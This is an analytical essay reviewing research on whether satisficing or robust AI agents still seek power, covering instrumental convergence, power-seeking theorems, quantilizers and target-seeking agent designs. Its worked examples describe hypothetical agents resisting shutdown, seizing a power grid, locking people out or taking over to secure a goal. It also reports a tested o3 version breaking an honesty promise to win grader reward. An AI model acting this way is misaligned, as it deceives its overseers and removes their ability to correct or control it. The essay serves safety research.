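Researchers can look for a threshold in the system itself by giving it a task in which it can overshoot. Roland Pihlakas and colleagues did this in 2025 with BioBlue, a set of simple simulations for language models. In some of them, a model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, much as an animal regulates its temperature, so overshooting was a failure too. The models understood the instructions and often did well for many steps, but then frequently drifted into increasing a quantity without limit, or into pursuing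 one goal and neglecting the others.

The initial success suggests that the models could follow a threshold, but not reliably over a long task. The drift looks like maximizing, though a model that had started copying its own recent actions could produce the same pattern. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so the results may not apply to current ones.

In 2024, Jingru Jia and colleagues tested the risk attitudes of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro by having them choose between lotteries. The models generally avoided risk, weighted losses more heavily than equal gains, and gave too much weight to small probabilities. People show the same tendencies, so the models may have picked them up from human writing. Avoiding risk also doesn't show that a model is satisficing, since a maximizer with a concave utility function does it too.

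Shumiao Ouyang and colleagues compared 30 language models in 2024 and found attitudes ranging from risk-averse to risk-seeking. Training a model to be harmless, helpful and honest made it more risk-averse. In an investment task, a moderate amount of this training improved the model's forecasts, but too much made them so cautious that an investor relying on them would have invested far too little.

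## Whether robust and satisficing agents still seek power

An agent that avoids risk or settles for good enough may still seek power. Some arguments that predict power-seeking in maximizers also apply to agents that don't maximize, and an agent that wants a large margin of safety may have its own reasons to take control. This casts doubt on the final step of the case for robust satisficing, which assumes that these arguments lose force if capable agents don't maximize.

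### What instrumental convergence claims

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means. An AI system that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems can both achieve more if they keep running, keep their present goals, and have more money and computing power. Later writers often group these means together as "power".

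Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds three claims here, each stronger than the last:

1. Some things would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
3. They would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. So the first claim can be true of an agent when the second and third are not. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human survival depends on the third claim.

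Satisficing doesn't affect the first claim, since an agent that needs only 50 is also more likely to reach it if it has more resources. It might weaken the other two, because an agent with modest needs has less reason to keep acquiring things.

### Counting the ways to choose

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that the tendency to seek power doesn't come from maximizing. They imagine a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function ranks death highest, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. Each such function therefore has two rearrangements that favor survival.

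A decision rule is retargetable if changing its settings can redirect its choices. If every setting that leads to a smaller set of outcomes has n rearrangements that lead to a larger set, and different settings share no rearrangements, then at least n times as many settings favor the larger set. Staying alive and gaining resources usually make more outcomes reachable, so most settings favor them. The theorem covers maximizers, agents that minimize utility, and satisficers that choose at random among acceptable outcomes.

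For example, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to three. The four outcomes have different utilities, two of which are above a satisficer's threshold. We can assign the utilities to the outcomes in 24 ways.

| Agent | Favors the larger door | Tied | Favors the smaller door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| Satisficer that picks at random among acceptable outcomes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
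| Satisficer that checks the smaller door first | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The random satisficer always goes through the larger door when both acceptable outcomes are behind it, which happens in half of the assignments. In the other half, each door has one acceptable outcome, so the agent is equally likely to use either. It therefore goes through the larger door 75 percent of the time, as often as the maximizer does. Any rule based only on utilities would give the same result, because each outcome is equally likely to have any given utility.

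The agent in the last row is closer to Simon's house seller, who takes the first acceptable offer. It uses the smaller door whenever the outcome behind that door is good enough. If three of the four outcomes were acceptable, it would use the smaller door 75 percent of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this agent, because its choice depends on where an outcome is as well as on its utility. So satisficing alone doesn't remove the tendency toward larger sets of options, but a low threshold can reverse it if the agent also considers the least disruptive option first.

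The theorem also describes agents that can bring about the outcome they select. A player who pressed buttons at random would soon be caught by the ghost, so random actions don't lead to power the way random goals do.

### Objections to the counting argument

Thorstad mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that the later paper generalizes. In their model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave, so most ways of assigning rewards to states make some other state more attractive.

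Thorstad objects that this supports a claim about avoiding shutdown, not about seeking control of humanity. An agent might resist shutdown so that it can go on saving whales. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they gave little argument for this. One could reply that a system that resists shutdown is dangerous if anything else is wrong with it, because it is hard to correct. Thorstad accepts that shutdown avoidance matters, but as a reason to doubt that we could simply switch off a system already seeking control.

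He also proposes a test of the counting method. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever. If larger sets of options attract most agents, most agents will choose Dreamland, and the danger is easy to avoid. If clever agents would instead regard these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. A defender of the method could count only the differences an agent is likely to care about, and the outside world surely has more of those than Dreamland. But this requires evidence about what AI systems care about, which the counting argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

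Thorstad's deepest objection is that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. For example, Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most rearrangements of his values would favor one of the crimes, but it isn't by chance that he helps her, and training doesn't assign values at random either.

Turner and Tadepalli partly answer this by also applying retargetability to the training process. If developers can direct a process toward many different ends by changing the reward, a mistake in the reward can also direct it toward an end they didn't want. They speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable. That is plausible, but real mistakes aren't random rearrangements, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often they would lead to power-seeking.

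Thorstad thinks language models understand too much about morality to make the cruder mistakes. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. Its answer is weak evidence of what a model would do under pressure. The later version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested usually broke an explicit promise to be honest when it expected the grader to reward doing so. Both cases suggest we should look at what training produces instead of counting possible goals.

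### Protection, options and chance

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the thesis. He defines power as the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an expected utility maximizer with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a surviving agent can usually do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

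Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices in all such cases. In his counterexample, which bears on satisficing, an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12 and leave the others at 1 in 12 each.

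| Agent | Chance of success if it rules out one outcome | Chance of success if it boosts one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Content with only one | 11% | 25% |

A satisficer with a low threshold resembles the agent in the top row. It seeks power to avoid a few bad outcomes but has little use for power to bring about the best one.

It also has less reason to gamble. Suppose an agent will succeed with probability s if it leaves things alone. A bid for near-total power makes success practically certain if it works, but ruins everything with probability p. The agent does better by trying only if

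1 − p > s.

An agent with a 30 percent chance of success would accept up to a 70 percent risk of ruin, while one with a modest goal and a 99 percent chance would accept less than 1 percent. This is the best reason to expect satisficers to be safer, but it gets weaker as agents become more capable. If a system could take control with only a 0.1 percent risk of ruin, doing so would improve its chances even for a goal it was already 99 percent sure of achieving. Tarsney likewise concludes that the thesis is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less so for agents in a world with many strong rivals.

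Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more skeptical. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly sampled desires. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. He finds that when the agent has more acts to choose from, or a series of choices to make, it favors acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency to acquire resources or to survive.

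In one of his examples, the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, a maximizer likes the first one best a tenth of the time, so it waits 90 percent of the time. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable prize waits 50 percent of the time if it finds half the prizes acceptable, and only 10 percent of the time if it finds nine in ten acceptable. Satisficing therefore weakens the preference for keeping options open, at least when an acceptable option is already available.

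An agent that prefers to keep its options open may still risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which the agent can take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent with random desires will probably play. This result depends on treating every path through the game as something the agent might value for its own sake. An agent with work to do elsewhere would take the exit. But Gallow is right that we can't infer a preference for eliminating people from a preference for options without knowing what the agent wants and what choices it faces. A world without people might even offer it fewer choices, since other agents often force us to make decisions.

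### Robustness as a form of power

Advocates of robust satisficing tend to present robustness as an alternative to grasping for more. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, argue that it is actually what makes instrumental convergence plausible. They separate three things that people call power:

- Resource control is the ability to direct things that matter to humanity, such as money, energy or other people's actions.
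- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change.
- Goal-agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which one the agent has.

Suppose two travelers take a bus to the airport, and only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. That traveler has more goal-robust power. Any agent that plans for a distant goal in a world it can't predict has a reason to want this kind of power. So if capable agents become robust, that is some evidence for convergence.

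But the threat to people comes from resource control, and Levinstein and Rushing doubt that robust plans generally require it. A mathematician needs enough money to live on, but becoming very rich might use up years she would rather spend on proofs. They also imagine an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. It could seize chip factories, but a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips might be a more reliable source of computing power. It could even fill the galaxy with hardy microbes that do the calculation and might survive disasters that would destroy a giant computer.

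They also describe cases where taking over might be the most robust plan. The system might see people, or a rival AI that people could build, as a threat to its survival, or it might need large amounts of a material that people need too. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. This estimate is a judgment rather than a calculation, but they give good reasons for avoiding both very high and very low numbers. Without knowing a system's goal, abilities and other options, we can't say whether its most robust plan would leave people alone.

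### How much insurance is enough

A satisficer's threshold limits how much of an outcome the agent wants, but not how sure it wants to be of getting it. For instance, an agent that follows the info-gap rule always prefers a little more robustness, whereas one that accepts any option Mogensen and Thorstad would call robustly satisfactory can stop seeking more.

Bostrom's satisficing paperclip maker shows how an agent with a modest goal can still seek power. Its goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, but it can never be certain that it has counted correctly. It can therefore always raise its probability of success slightly by counting again, building better sensors, or guarding the boxes. If it maximizes that probability, it has a use for unlimited resources.

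Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks this failure is probably easy to avoid. Developers could round the agent's estimated chance of success, or slightly penalize each further action or use of resources. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the total is wrong, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. If the agent rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent, its estimate reaches 100 percent after two recounts and it has no reason to continue. If each recount instead carries a penalty equal to a 0.01 percent chance of failure, the agent also stops after two, because a third would reduce the chance of failure by only 0.009 percentage points.

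These fixes stop endless recounting, but they don't rule out a single drastic step. Suppose the agent could cut the chance of error from 1 percent to 0.001 percent by locking everyone else out of the factory. If each action carries a penalty, the lockout beats two recounts because it achieves more and counts as one action. With rounding, the lockout and the two recounts tie at 100 percent, so the agent is indifferent between them. A penalty for using resources would help only if it reflected what other people lose.

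Uncertainty about the world can make a robust agent more or less likely to seek power. Suppose the paperclip maker has three plans, and we measure how large an error each can tolerate before the agent misses its target.

| Plan | Error it tolerates about supplies | Error it tolerates about people's reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Use current supplies | 10% | 80% |
| Store spare wire and a generator | 40% | 70% |
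| Seize the local power grid | 90% | 5% |

If the agent worries only about supplies and wants the most robust plan, it seizes the grid. If it worries only about how people will react, it uses its current supplies, because seizing the grid might provoke a response it can't predict. An agent that needs a plan that tolerates 30 percent error about both supplies and reactions stores the wire and the generator, then stops. But if it needs that tolerance only for supplies, its rule also allows it to seize the grid.

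Whether doubts about its model make an agent cautious depends on what it doubts. An agent that suspects its model of people is wrong has a reason not to provoke them. But people are also among the hardest things to predict, and an agent could make its plans safer by limiting what they can do. Gallow's finding that agents favor acts that leave less to chance also suggests that an agent might limit people, although he notes that trying to eliminate humanity could itself leave a great deal to chance.

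Eckersley places more hope in uncertainty about the goal. He conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives won't, unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. The exception is also large, because people who can switch a system off threaten nearly any objective it might have. Still, uncertainty about what is worth wanting gives an agent a reason to keep people around who might disagree with it, and uncertainty about the facts alone may not.

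### Quantilizers

Some researchers have tried to build the limit into the agent's decision rule. The best-known design is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015). In the announcement's example, a maximizer told to make money on the stock market would give no weight to whether it accidentally caused a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base policy, a probability distribution over actions such as those a typical human trader might take. It ranks these actions by estimated utility, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of the trader's distribution.

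The design comes with a guarantee. A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. For any cost c that is never negative, even one that nobody has thought to measure, it follows that

expected c under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the base policy.

If human traders cause a crash once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000. A maximizer has no such limit and will choose a one-in-a-million action every time if that action has the highest estimated value.

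In the earlier search example, a fault inflated the estimate for one option in a thousand. A quantilizer that uses the whole pool of options as its base gets the following results.

| Fraction q | Share of its choices that are faulty | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |

With q at 1 percent, it has no information about the fault but still does better than the satisficer, which got 2.27. With q at 0.1 percent, it picks only faulty options. Someone therefore has to choose q without knowing how common the faults are.

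A quantilizer's main weakness is its base policy, which has to be both safe and good enough to improve on. For a task that people manage once in a million attempts, a quantilizer would need a q of about one in a million to succeed reliably. If people also cause a disaster once in a million attempts, that quantilizer could cause one every time without violating its guarantee. A poor base policy can also bring back power-seeking. If the base policy is equally likely to choose each of the four outcomes behind the two doors, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 behaves exactly like the random satisficer and uses the larger door 75 percent of the time. If the base policy uses that door only 3 percent of the time, the same quantilizer uses it at most 6 percent of the time.

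Long tasks weaken the guarantee as well. An agent that quantilizes each of 20 steps separately, with q = 0.5, can make a harmful sequence of actions up to 2<sup>20</sup> (about a million) times as likely as it is under the base policy. Quantilizing over whole plans avoids this, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so the calculation soon becomes impractical.

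### Agents that aim for a target

SatisfIA, a volunteer research project, designs agents that don't maximize at all. Instead, they have an "aspiration", such as making the expected value of some quantity equal to a target. If the target is in the middle of the possible range, the maximum would not satisfy the agent, whereas it would satisfy an ordinary satisficer, which only needs at least a certain amount.

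The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach. At each step it picks one action that would overshoot the target and one that would undershoot it, then chooses between them with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. Suppose it can buy one or two packs of three apples, and its target is four apples. It buys one pack with probability two-thirds and two packs with probability one-third. After each step, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps.

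SatisfIA proves that this method reaches any feasible target on average, but individual outcomes can still be extreme. An agent asked to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level could meet that target on average by tossing a weighted coin to choose between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Targets for reliability have the same problem. If an agent has to succeed with a probability between 95 and 97 percent, a takeover that guarantees success is outside the range. But the agent could still succeed 96 percent of the time by taking over in 96 percent of cases and deliberately failing in the rest.

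The design therefore needs separate safety criteria to choose among the many policies that reach the target, and simple criteria don't work well. In one SatisfIA example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. When told to keep its remaining target near the middle of what was still possible, the agent harvested the maximum on the first two days. When told to keep each day's harvest moderate, it did nothing for four days and then had to harvest the maximum on the last two. Both criteria take only the next step into account. SatisfIA is also studying criteria that cover later steps, such as limiting how much disorder the agent could cause if it tried.

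The guarantee's main weakness is that it holds only if the agent's model of the world is correct. If the market turns out to be closed a third of the time, an agent that expects four apples on average gets about 2.7. So an agent in an unpredictable world loses the guarantee where it would be most useful, although it may still behave more moderately than a maximizer with the same faulty model.

SatisfIA also leaves open what happens if the agent has something else maximize on its behalf, which is close to Armstrong's worry about satisficers. The design requires a hand-written decision procedure separate from the world model. This excludes an agent that consists of a single large neural network, so developers couldn't simply add the design to a language model that makes its own decisions.
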